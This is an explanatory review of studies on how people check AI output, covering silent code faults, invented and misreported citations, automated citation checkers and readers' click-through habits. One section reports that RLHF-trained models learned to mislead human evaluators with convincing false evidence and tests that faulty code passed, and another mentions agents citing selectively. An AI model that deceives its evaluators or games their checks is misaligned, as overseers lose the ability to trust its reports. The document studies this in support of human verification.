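People can check code by running it as well as reading it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how 36 people with at least basic Python skills checked a coding agent's work. Each person completed two rounds of three short tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with an obvious fault for another, and code with a silent fault for the third. Code with an obvious fault failed the built-in checks, while code with a silent fault passed them. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent.

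They fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults, or 39%. The rate varied greatly by task:

| Task | Silent fault | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 |
| Build attendance lists | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
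| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Total members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

A simple test can expose the billing fault. If a member has one charge and an equal refund, the total should be zero, but the faulty code gives the full charge. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the fault.

Most of the misses happened even though the participant had made some effort to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something beyond the built-in checks. Of the 43 faults that remained, participants missed 34 because they never produced evidence that could have exposed the fault. In 23 of those 34 cases, the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, the participant tested for a different problem, and in six they relied on the built-in checks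 alone. In another five cases, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen. In the last four, they recognised the fault but failed to fix it.

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 faults they left in place. Time spent was a better guide than confidence. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of that difference may be the time it took to repair the code.

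After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to run extra checks than before, but more of those checks addressed the task's requirements. Feedback about specific misses may be more useful than a general reminder to check carefully, although practice could also explain the improvement.

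People may pay closer attention for a while after seeing a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the pattern may not hold up.

The researchers planted these faults in short exercises, and the 39% depends on which faults they chose. Using only billing-type faults would have given a much higher figure. Professional programmers working on code they know might also do better.

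### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could make errors harder to spot because it trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to approve. People rate a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model then learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters approve a wrong answer because it looks right, the training rewards the model for producing convincing answers even when they are wrong.

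In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to questions about long passages, and gave 10 students with Python experience ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF training, people approved more of the models' outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The miss rate, or the share of incorrect outputs that people approved, rose from 30% to 48% on programs. On questions it rose from 41% to 65% with one training setup and from 47% to 70% with another. The trained models produced more convincing false evidence, and some of their faulty programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

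These figures are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that major bugs in the code made the training setup unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

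The programming experiment has another weakness as a test of human approval. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people tend to write simple tests, and it correlated fairly well with the evaluators' verdicts. But a model that learns to pass simple tests will also pass the simple tests that evaluators write, so the result mainly concerns the danger of training on weak tests.

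The incentive is real, but these experiments no longer give a reliable estimate of its effect. The newer studies don't provide one either, because neither Kaufman and Murali nor Dissanayake and colleagues compared models before and after training. They show that people miss many errors in AI output, but not that training on approval is the cause.

### AI critics

Another AI system could point out errors that a reader would miss. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses showing model-written critiques to people who rate AI output. It warns that a persuasive explanation may lead raters to defer to the AI every time, which would defeat the purpose of having them.

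AI can write good critiques of scientific papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 comments by human and AI reviewers on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each comment was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. The AI reviewers' comments met all three criteria more often than those of the top-rated human reviewers. The AI reviewers also raised valid criticisms that the humans had missed, but they repeated one another much more than the humans did, so a second AI reviewer would add less than a second person.

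The study measured the quality of the comments, not whether editors who read them make better decisions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) comes closer to testing that, by studying people who rate whether claims are accurate. Raters who saw an AI assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on claims the assistant got wrong. Showing raters two contrasting AI outputs, or only search results, avoided this harm. But neither form of help improved their ratings when the assistant was right, so the raters may have ignored the help.

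A critique may also make reviewers think alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small feasibility study in which four people rated a conference paper with the help of the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The study is too small to show whether the critique caused the agreement, and there is no correct rating to compare the scores with. If the critique did cause it, four reviewers who share a critique provide less independent judgement than their number suggests.

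A critic is probably most useful when the reader can test its comment. For example, the reader can check the comment "This code ignores refunds" with one charge and one refund. If the critic only says that the code looks sound, the reader has no more evidence than when the coding agent said so.

### Better displays and more expertise

Some displays seem to help people catch more errors. *ExCritique* (2026) tested an interactive tool for finding faults in large sets of AI-written explanations. Participants found more problem cases with it than with a baseline tool, even in a short session. However, the tool may have helped them look at more examples without making them better at judging each one.

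In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a highlighted path helped because people could see when it ran through a wall. A green tick beside "price confirmed" gives no such evidence, because it only repeats the agent's claim. Better displays may therefore help when they show evidence of an error, but may do harm when they make the agent's account more attractive.

The evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, self-rated Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only seven participants were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Kaufman and Murali found no sign that programming experience, Python skill or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy in judging assertions. Expertise may have mattered more in *Looks Fine to Me* because participants had to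 devise a test that exposed the fault and then repair the code, while Kaufman and Murali's participants only had to accept or reject assertions.

The useful expertise may also have nothing to do with AI or programming. The participants in the aquarium task worked in technology, but most of them needed to know that Washington residents pay a different price. If the clinic manager knows that the clinic uses 80 boxes of gloves a month, she can see that 500 would last about six months.

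## What does checking claims against sources catch?

Suppose the agent's report includes the claim that laboratory tests found no latex in Supplier A's gloves, with a link to a test report. The clinic manager knows how many gloves her clinic uses, but she can't use that knowledge to check this claim. If the claim is wrong, a patient with a latex allergy could have a severe reaction. A full check has six steps, and the claim can fail at any of them.

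| Step | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the source exist? | The link is dead, and the laboratory has no record of the report |
| 2. Is it the source described? | The link opens the supplier's brochure instead of a laboratory report |
| 3. Does it contain the claim? | The laboratory tested the gloves for leaks, and its report never mentions latex |
| 4. Does it support the claim as worded? | The laboratory tested one batch of one size, but the claim covers all the gloves |
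| 5. Is it reliable and current? | The tests took place before the supplier moved to a new factory |
| 6. Does other evidence contradict it? | A regulator recalled the gloves last month after finding latex in them |

Steps 1 and 2 usually take only a quick search. For step 3 the manager has to find the right passage, and searching for the claim's exact words may miss it because the AI may have reworded its source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of mistakes in AI research reports, therefore tells its human checkers to search for paraphrases as well. Step 4 requires reading both texts closely. Steps 5 and 6 take her beyond the cited document, and step 6 has no natural end because there is always somewhere else to look.

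### References that do not exist

A language model can make up a reference by combining real researchers' names with a plausible title. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many untraceable references had reached published research. It covered 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight leading AI and computer security conferences, with about 2.2 million citations.

The software looked up each cited title in bibliographic databases and then on the open web. It scored how similar the cited title was to the closest match by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. A score below 0.9, roughly a difference of one or two words in a long title, triggered a manual check.

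The software flagged 2,530 citations, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them by hand. They found that 1,301 were real papers, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. Of the 739, 603 were untraceable and 136 gave wrong details for a real work. At least one invalid citation appeared in 604 papers (1.07%). That share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

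AI may explain the rise in 2025, but it can't explain most of the earlier cases, because the share was already close to 0.9% before chatbots became common. People also copy mistakes from one another. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, apparently because the "cite" button on a popular website for conference papers supplied it.

Xu and colleagues regard their count of invalid citations as a lower bound, and the true number could be much higher. They checked 400 of the citations their software had accepted and found no errors. But if 0.75% of the accepted citations were invalid, a sample of 400 would still contain no invalid ones about 5% of the time. The sample therefore can't rule out some 16,000 missed errors, more than twenty times their count.

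They also surveyed researchers, and of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 (76.7%) said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. With so few people, the true share who don't check thoroughly could plausibly be from about 59% to 88%. Reviewers may also have overstated their diligence, which would make the problem worse than these figures show.

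Invented references are far more common when someone asks a model for a reading list. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and 14% to 95% of each model's references were invalid. Nearly all the models came out in 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Turning on web search made no consistent difference, but the researchers used an outside service that may not have activated the vendors' full search tools.

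Fabrication rates also depend on how a study defines fabrication. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) counts a reference with the wrong year as real, but counts a real title with another work's authors as fabricated. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checking, labels a reference "hallucinated" if critical details are clearly inconsistent, and those details could include the year. A wrong year could therefore raise the fabrication rate in one study and leave it unchanged in the other.

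### Court filings and consultants' reports

Lawyers have also cited court cases that never happened. In the leading English judgment, *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court dealt with two such matters together. In one of them, a solicitor had relied on 45 citations, and 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the quoted passages or did not support the argument, so those citations would have failed at step 3 or 4. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had not checked it.

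Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, said that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it does when they rely on a trainee's work. The court referred the lawyers involved to their regulators.

By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred decisions about invented material in court filings. Nobody can turn that count into a rate, because it leaves out inventions that went unnoticed and there is no total for filings prepared with AI. Invented cases are probably more likely to be caught in court than elsewhere, since the other side has a strong reason to look them up.

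Checking sources has also exposed false references in consultancies' reports. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The government published a corrected version and said that the recommendations had not changed. A month later, journalists found false references in a health workforce plan that Deloitte's Canadian firm had written for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The firm stood by the plan's conclusions.

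In *AI Output*, a column for internal auditors, Hom (2026) refers to new headlines about well-known accounting firms and notes that human reviewers had missed some of the invented sources. She now opens every source herself for important work.

A recommendation can be sound even if a reference is false. But the reader has then lost the evidence for at least one claim.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

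AI tools that search the web can link to a real page and still misreport it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write research reports with citations. The links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but the models did worst on factual accuracy. More searching reduced their accuracy but not the quality of their links. A reader who clicks a few links and finds relevant pages could easily trust the report too much.

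A single word can decide whether a source supports a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a report that described a Taylor series, a way of writing a mathematical function, as a finite sum. The cited page was about Taylor series but defined them as infinite sums. The citation passes the first two steps but fails when someone compares the claim's wording with the page's.

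*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects figures from other tests. In a 2025 test of 100 research tasks, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with search. At those rates, between two and nine of the 40 claims in the clinic's report would lack support. In a 2026 test based on 100 tasks from users of the search tool Perplexity, the best system scored 65% on citation quality. The tests used different tasks and scoring methods, so the lower score doesn't show that the tools got worse.

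In some research tools, one model searches and takes notes, and another writes the report. The report can match the notes and still be wrong, because the notes may contain the mistake. The manager should therefore compare the claim with the original web page, not with the tool's summary of it.

For news, the main evidence is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, including claims that the cited source did not support and answers with no sources. When they counted other faults too, such as wrong facts and missing context, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem.

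Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate of sourcing problems, with problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The journalists asked the assistants to use material from the journalists' own broadcasters where possible, which may have made sourcing harder than in ordinary use.

When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk made a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed its answer to a Radio France programme. The link instead opened a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. The programme was also satire, so even a correct link would have led to an unsuitable source.

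These answers date from May and June 2025, and the assistants have changed since then. They had already been improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of testing. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a summary from one of the participating broadcasters, reports that the organisers wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no successor seems to have appeared yet. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026. Most readers are unlikely to notice such errors, since only 4% of people in a 2026 survey said they always or often click through to the original source, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

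There is much less evidence on how often AI systems rely on outdated sources or overlook contrary evidence. The assistants in the news study did badly on fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Outdated figures probably explain part of the difference, but the study did not measure how much.

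People misuse real sources too. A short letter published in 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Other authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 analysis which found that fewer than 20% of the citing works mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. The letter exists and contains the finding, so the error shows up only at step 4.

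### Which citations reviewers skip

Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who review research papers and surveyed another 203. They sorted citations into seven types by purpose and asked how thoroughly reviewers check each type when they don't know the cited work.

The results come from a statistical model that compares each type of citation with background citations. For citations of a method, the coefficient β is 1.27, so the odds that a reviewer reports more thorough checking are about 3.6 times as high as for background citations (the odds ratio, e^β).

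| Purpose of the citation | Odds ratio for more thorough checking |
|---|---|
| A method the authors used | 3.6 |
| Data for comparison | 2.9 |
| A theory or equation the authors used | 2.2 |
| Other relevant work | 2.1 |
| Criticism of earlier work | 1.3 (no clear difference from background) |
| Background | 1 |
| Other data or information | 0.9 (no clear difference from background) |

Reviewers therefore check citations for background, criticism and "other data" least. Most of the clinic's supplier report, with its prices, delivery times and test results, would count as "other data". Reviewers considered these citations more important than background ones but checked them no more thoroughly.

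Lack of time was the most common obstacle (88%), followed by difficulty finding the exact passage in the source (63%) and trouble getting access to the cited paper (40%). AI tools could make the passage easy to find by linking each claim to the sentence that supports it, but someone would still have to read that sentence in context.

The survey relies on reviewers' own accounts of their habits, and fewer than 5% of the people invited completed it. Academic reviewers may also behave differently from a manager about to spend £2,100.

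### Errors that survive a source check

A claim can match its source and still be false because the source is wrong. If Supplier A's website falsely describes its gloves as latex-free, the agent can quote it accurately, and the claim will pass the first four steps. The manager might become suspicious at step 5 because the supplier has an interest in the answer. But at step 6 she can find the error only if someone else has tested the gloves and published the result.

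Selective citation is harder to notice. The agent might cite five positive reviews and leave out thirty complaints about late deliveries. All five reviews are real and the report quotes them correctly, so checking each one won't reveal the problem. To find the complaints, the manager would have to search for reviews herself.

The report may also draw a false conclusion from true claims. Suppose Supplier A charges £4.20 for a box of 100 gloves, Supplier B charges £5 for a box of 150, and the agent concludes that A is cheaper. Both prices match the suppliers' websites, but the conclusion is wrong because A's gloves cost 4.2p each and B's about 3.3p. Direct inspection can catch this mistake if the report gives the box sizes.

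Checking claims against sources can miss claims that have no citation. If the report calls Supplier A "the most dependable of the six" without citing anything, someone who works through the list of citations won't check that claim. The manager can ask the agent for evidence, but the agent may then cite selectively, searching for a source that fits what it has already written.

### Automated citation checkers

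Software can look up references much faster than people can, but its flags are less reliable when invalid references are rare. Xu and colleagues' software checked reading lists written by models, in which about half of the references were invalid. In a sample of the references it rejected, 98% really were invalid. In published papers, only 29% of the citations it flagged were invalid. It wrongly flagged fewer than one citation in 1,000, but invalid citations were so rare that most of its flags were false alarms.

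The automated lookup in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* did worse, matching human labels on only 46% of a sample. It could not distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one its databases don't cover. The researchers therefore added a language model with web search to review the references the lookup had rejected or could not resolve. But the lookup also turned out to be unreliable when it accepted references as real, and the procedure did not review those.

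Language models can also be poor judges of references without a separate lookup. Xu and colleagues gave the same 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references to check. On average, the models caught 46% of the invalid references and wrongly rejected 70% of the valid ones. Their overall accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The same doubts about the models' age and access to web search apply here.

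Checking whether a source supports a claim requires more judgement. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) notes that this is hard even for strong models, and treats any single automated verdict as uncertain. The checker also needs the right evidence. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) had three models rate how verifiable the citations in medical answers were. Without data to check the citations against, the models agreed no more often than chance, and the study concludes that ratings made this way measure how plausible a citation looks.

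Comparisons with experts give the best idea of how far to trust these tools, but raw agreement can mislead because two people who guess will sometimes agree. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

*GANDR* (2026), a system that audits claims in AI-written legal answers, assigns each claim one of four verdicts. Its developers compared it with two people with legal training on 131 claims where the two people agreed. The system gave the same verdict as they did on 45.8% of the claims. The published kappa of about 0.275 implies that about 25% agreement would be expected by chance. The two people's kappa with each other was 0.846. The system often matched their judgment that a claim lacked proper support but gave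 a different verdict, so it may be more useful for flagging doubtful claims than for explaining what is wrong with them.

The comparison may also overstate how well the system performs. It excludes the claims on which the two people disagreed, which were probably the hardest. The people also labelled claims that the system had already extracted from each answer, so the test could not reveal any claims the system had missed.

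Automated checkers can agree with people much more closely than in the legal study. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in AI search tools, compared a model with three human annotators on five classification tasks and found kappas between 0.788 and 0.879. The annotators agreed with one another about as well as those in the legal study, so vague categories don't explain the difference. The legal claims may have been harder to judge. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a checker will work on another.

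Some comparisons don't involve experts. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and citations and found no clear winner at judging factual support. But six other models supplied the answers counted as correct, so a high score could mean that a tested model makes the same mistakes as those six.

Which way a checker errs matters as well as how often. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims from AI-written reports, and a model agreed with them 69% of the time on whether the cited sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, or about a quarter of all the claims, the model accepted a claim that the researchers rejected. Agreement rose to 75% after the study excluded one system whose claims were hard to interpret.

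The clinic manager could use a checker like this to decide which sources to open first, starting with those cited for the claims it rejects. Its approval would be much weaker evidence than a rejection, so she would still have to read the laboratory report herself before giving the gloves to a patient with a latex allergy.

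## Do people check the sources, and what makes them?

The clinic manager's agent gives her a link for every claim, but people who see AI answers with links seldom click on them. The best record of ordinary behaviour is a Pew Research Center study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults who let software track them during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary placed above the search results. Only 1% of visits to pages with a summary led to a click on a source it cited.

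When there was a summary, people also clicked on ordinary search results less often (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one) and stopped browsing more often (26% compared with 16%). These differences remained after the researchers allowed for the type of query and each person's habits. But the summaries may not have caused the differences, because Google may show summaries for questions that people would have dropped quickly anyway.

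The 1% is probably a slight undercount. The researchers counted only the first three cited links, and only when the person went to one of them next. They also collected the search pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, and Google may have changed some summaries by then. But even several times 1% would be low. Many searches, such as those for a film's release date, don't need a check because little depends on the answer.

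People seem to click on sources more when their task is to judge an answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of the nine, at about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them. The students still mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5.

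These rates are rough because they come from 12 students using chatbots from mid-2025. They may also understate how much the students checked. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if the rates count references rather than answers, 12% means students opened about one source per answer.

### Checks that leave no click

A reader who never clicks on a citation may have checked the claim in another way. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded the pages that 199 people opened while answering six factual questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's links made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited. Counting citation clicks would therefore have missed nearly all of their checking. Readers may also know the answer already, ask a colleague, or find what they need in the preview that appears when they hover over a link.

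Interacting more with sources doesn't always change how people use them. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared four ways of displaying a chatbot's sources to people writing essays. Those who had the sources in a sidebar hovered over them an average of 33 times, far more than people with two of the other designs. Yet the essays in all four groups cited an average of between 5.4 and 5.5 sources.

People's own accounts suggest that checking is common. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI systems at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verify the answers, and 14 said they always do. Reviewing the sources the AI system provides was one of the most common methods they reported. Some respondents may remember the times they checked better than the times they didn't. They may also have been thinking of questions that mattered to them,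 while the browsing data cover every search.

### Who checks, and whether it helps

Yazan and colleagues showed each participant the chatbot's answer along with the question. Three of the six answers, chosen at random, were wrong. Participants could click a button to search Google, or use any other website or AI tool.

Of the 199 participants, 82 opened non-AI websites for all six questions, 54 for only some, and 63 for none. But when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people described checking only under certain conditions. Many people who think they choose which answers to check may actually check nearly everything or nothing, although some of the 115 may have switched between websites and AI tools. When AI tools are also counted as sources, 28% of participants consulted none besides the chatbot.

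These figures probably overstate how much people check in daily life. The search button was a constant reminder to check, and participants knew that software was recording the pages they opened. Most people who started the survey dropped out after the introduction, which the researchers attribute to having to install that software.

Participants were about as likely to open a website when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. The strongest predictor measured was trust in chatbots. Participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 93% lower odds of opening a website (β = −2.72). But trust explained only part of the variation between people. The unexplained differences had a standard deviation of 5.33 on the same log-odds scale, about twice the effect of trust.

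Participants rated their trust after answering all six questions, so it is also unclear whether trust affected how much they checked or the reverse. Someone who looked up every answer would probably have found some of the chatbot's mistakes, and could have trusted chatbots less as a result.

Opening more web pages did not make participants more accurate. Their final answers depended heavily on what the chatbot had told them. The odds of a correct answer were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

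The choice of questions may be partly responsible. The researchers took the wrong options from misleading search results, so a quick search could easily turn up a page that supported the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The answer key gave 2009, for France, but other sources give 2000, when Estonia created a legal basis for internet access. To choose between the dates, a participant would have had to notice the difference between the two laws. Web searches might help more with a question like the price of a box of gloves.

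People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting them as an alternative way to verify answers, but their data support this only weakly. People who generally used more AI tools did better overall, but individual participants did no better on questions where they used more tools than usual. People who use several AI tools may simply be better at such questions. The association was also clear only when the first chatbot was right, so the study doesn't show that a second AI tool exposes the first one's errors.

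### What a citation does to trust

A citation may make readers trust an answer more, even if they never open the source. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said a link makes it seem as if the AI system "actually went in and did research". That isn't a safe conclusion, because *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that AI research agents open few of the links they cite.

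Warren and colleagues also summarise a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people felt more confident in their own answers when an AI system's answers came with sources. Checking the sources helped people judge when to rely on the system, but they still accepted some wrong answers. If participants chose whether to check, part of the benefit may come from existing differences between people who check sources and people who don't.

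In 2024, Kim and another group found something similar with medical questions. As Yazan and colleagues describe it, people who searched the web agreed less blindly with the AI system and gave more accurate answers. But participants who had the AI system were still less accurate overall than those without it.

In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues found that displaying sources had little effect on trust. They showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers came with source icons or a confidence rating, and others had neither. People who saw source icons trusted the answer slightly more than people who saw a confidence percentage (d = 0.16), but not detectably more than people who saw neither. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the icons and ratings no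 longer affected their trust.

The participants were also poor at noticing errors. One wrong answer gave a starting dose five times too high, and another recommended watering a snake plant every day. On a five-point scale of accuracy, participants rated the wrong answers 3.63 on average and the right ones 3.78. Changing the confidence rating from low to high raised the average by about as much, from 3.62 to 3.77. A high confidence rating on a wrong answer could therefore cancel out what little ability people had to recognise the error.

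Participants gave their first impressions of a picture. They could not click on the sources, and nothing depended on their judgement. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how citations affect readers in real use, when they can open the sources and may have to act on the answer.

### Warnings and quoted passages

Warnings could point readers to the claims that most need checking. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI system's output reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. We would expect both effects if the highlights mainly made people more suspicious.

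Readers may also treat the absence of a warning as approval. One interviewee took a high confidence rating to mean that the AI system had already verified its answer, so she would not need to. Others thought the rating meant the probability that the answer was correct, or the share of the answer that came from the source. Some switched between meanings during the interview.

Quoting the relevant passage beside a claim makes the claim easier to check. Reviewers of research papers often struggle to find the right passage, and people in the maze experiments caught more errors when checking took less effort. Warren and colleagues' interviewees also preferred to see excerpts, ideally in a menu that opens within the answer.

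*Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested a display of this kind. A reader can unfold a citation to see excerpts from the source, then unfold the citations within an excerpt to see the evidence behind it. In a lab study, participants with this display wrote substantially better revisions of AI-written claims, for about as much effort as with a tool for chatting with papers. This is better evidence than a stated preference, but participants were asked to revise the claims, which is easier than noticing an error unprompted.

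A quotation can also leave out something important. The next sentence in the source might say that the laboratory tested only one batch of gloves, so the clinic manager would still need to see the surrounding text.

### Evidence before the answer

People who read the answer first may look only for evidence that agrees with it. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave five graduate students a chatbot that showed evidence in tables beside its answers. The students read the answer first, then searched the tables for matching entries. One checked "a couple of strings of information" and decided the answer looked right.

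The researchers then built VArify, a system for food scientists that draws on a database of links between foods, chemicals and diseases. Software extracted these links from more than 155,000 scientific papers. Before the answer appears, the user sees a short summary of the evidence and has to tick a box to confirm that they have reviewed it. A diagram first shows broad groups of foods and chemicals. The user can open a group to see individual links, then open a link to read the sentence it came from, so they can save detailed reading for places where something looks wrong.

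Six food scientists tried the system. One of them doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, opened the source, and found that experimenters had injected it into the fruit. The same person noticed surprisingly little evidence on heart disease and traced the gap to a search for "pulmonary heart disease" instead of "heart disease". Two participants sometimes overlooked the box they had to tick, and one of them found the delayed answer confusing.

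The study had no comparison group, and Lee and colleagues say it does not establish that the design reduces overreliance. The two clearest catches came from one participant, who had the expertise to find the results odd. Someone who knew nothing about curcumin would have had little reason to open that source. The opening summary could also mislead users, because a language model writes it and may leave out relevant evidence. If the system fails to retrieve a fact that the user doesn't already know, the user can't tell from the screen that it is missing.

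### A named expert who checks first

An organisation can also have an expert check AI material before anyone else reads it. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) reports a study of this in a first-year economics course at a UK university. In 2024/25, the lecturer for the second half used Google's NotebookLM to make podcasts, question-and-answer lists and study guides from uploaded documents. A teaching assistant whom the students knew checked everything against the course documents and corrected it. The materials carried her name and the label "AI-generated and academically verified". The first half of the course had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before.

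Each year, 85 students took an exam with 50 marks for each half of the course. In the table, 30 marks is the boundary for an upper second, the grade that many UK employers require.

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark, first half (no materials) | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
| Average mark, second half (materials in 2024/25) | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |
| Marks below 30, first half | 7.1% | 18.8% | +11.8 points |
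| Marks below 30, second half | 23.5% | 10.6% | −12.9 points |

Dang and Nguyen used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the half without the materials from the change in the half with them:

0.73 − (−1.61) = 2.34 marks

For the share of marks below 30, the same calculation gives −12.9 − 11.8 = −24.7 percentage points. About three-quarters of the average gain came from the lowest-scoring fifth of students. Removing a few of the lowest marks from 2023/24 shrinks the average gain, which is then no longer clearly different from zero. The effect on marks below 30 is more robust.

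Most of the average gain comes from a fall in first-half marks rather than a rise in second-half marks, because the calculation assumes that second-half marks would have fallen just as much without the materials. But students revised for both halves together, so they may have spent more time on the half with new materials and neglected the other. Dang and Nguyen point out that students' marks in the two halves became more closely correlated, which counts against this explanation, though the change could be due to chance. The second half also had unusually many low marks in 2023/24. With only one earlier year to compare, they can't rule out that 2023/24 was a bad year and that marks would have recovered anyway.

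Even if the materials helped, the teaching assistant's checking may not be the reason. No group received the same materials unchecked, and quizzes and podcasts could help weaker students whether or not anyone had checked them.

The case for this approach therefore depends more on how much time it takes. The assistant estimated that producing and checking the materials took about 30 minutes a week, or 2.5 hours in total. If the 85 students had each spent ten minutes a week checking them instead, they would have spent about 71 hours between them. The clinic manager is the only reader of her supplier report, so asking a colleague to check it would save little unless the colleague worked faster or knew more about gloves. A clinic that gives the same AI-written leaflet to hundreds of patients has much more to gain.

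An error that the expert misses reaches every reader, and the label may make readers less likely to catch it. After the exam, a research assistant collected comments from 36 students. One had been waiting for a mistake but "relaxed and actually learned" once she knew that the teaching assistant had checked the material. Another said that the label made him more critical. Exam marks don't measure how many errors the teaching assistant missed. Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can stay in use after the checking has become careless, and they recommend recording who checked what and when.

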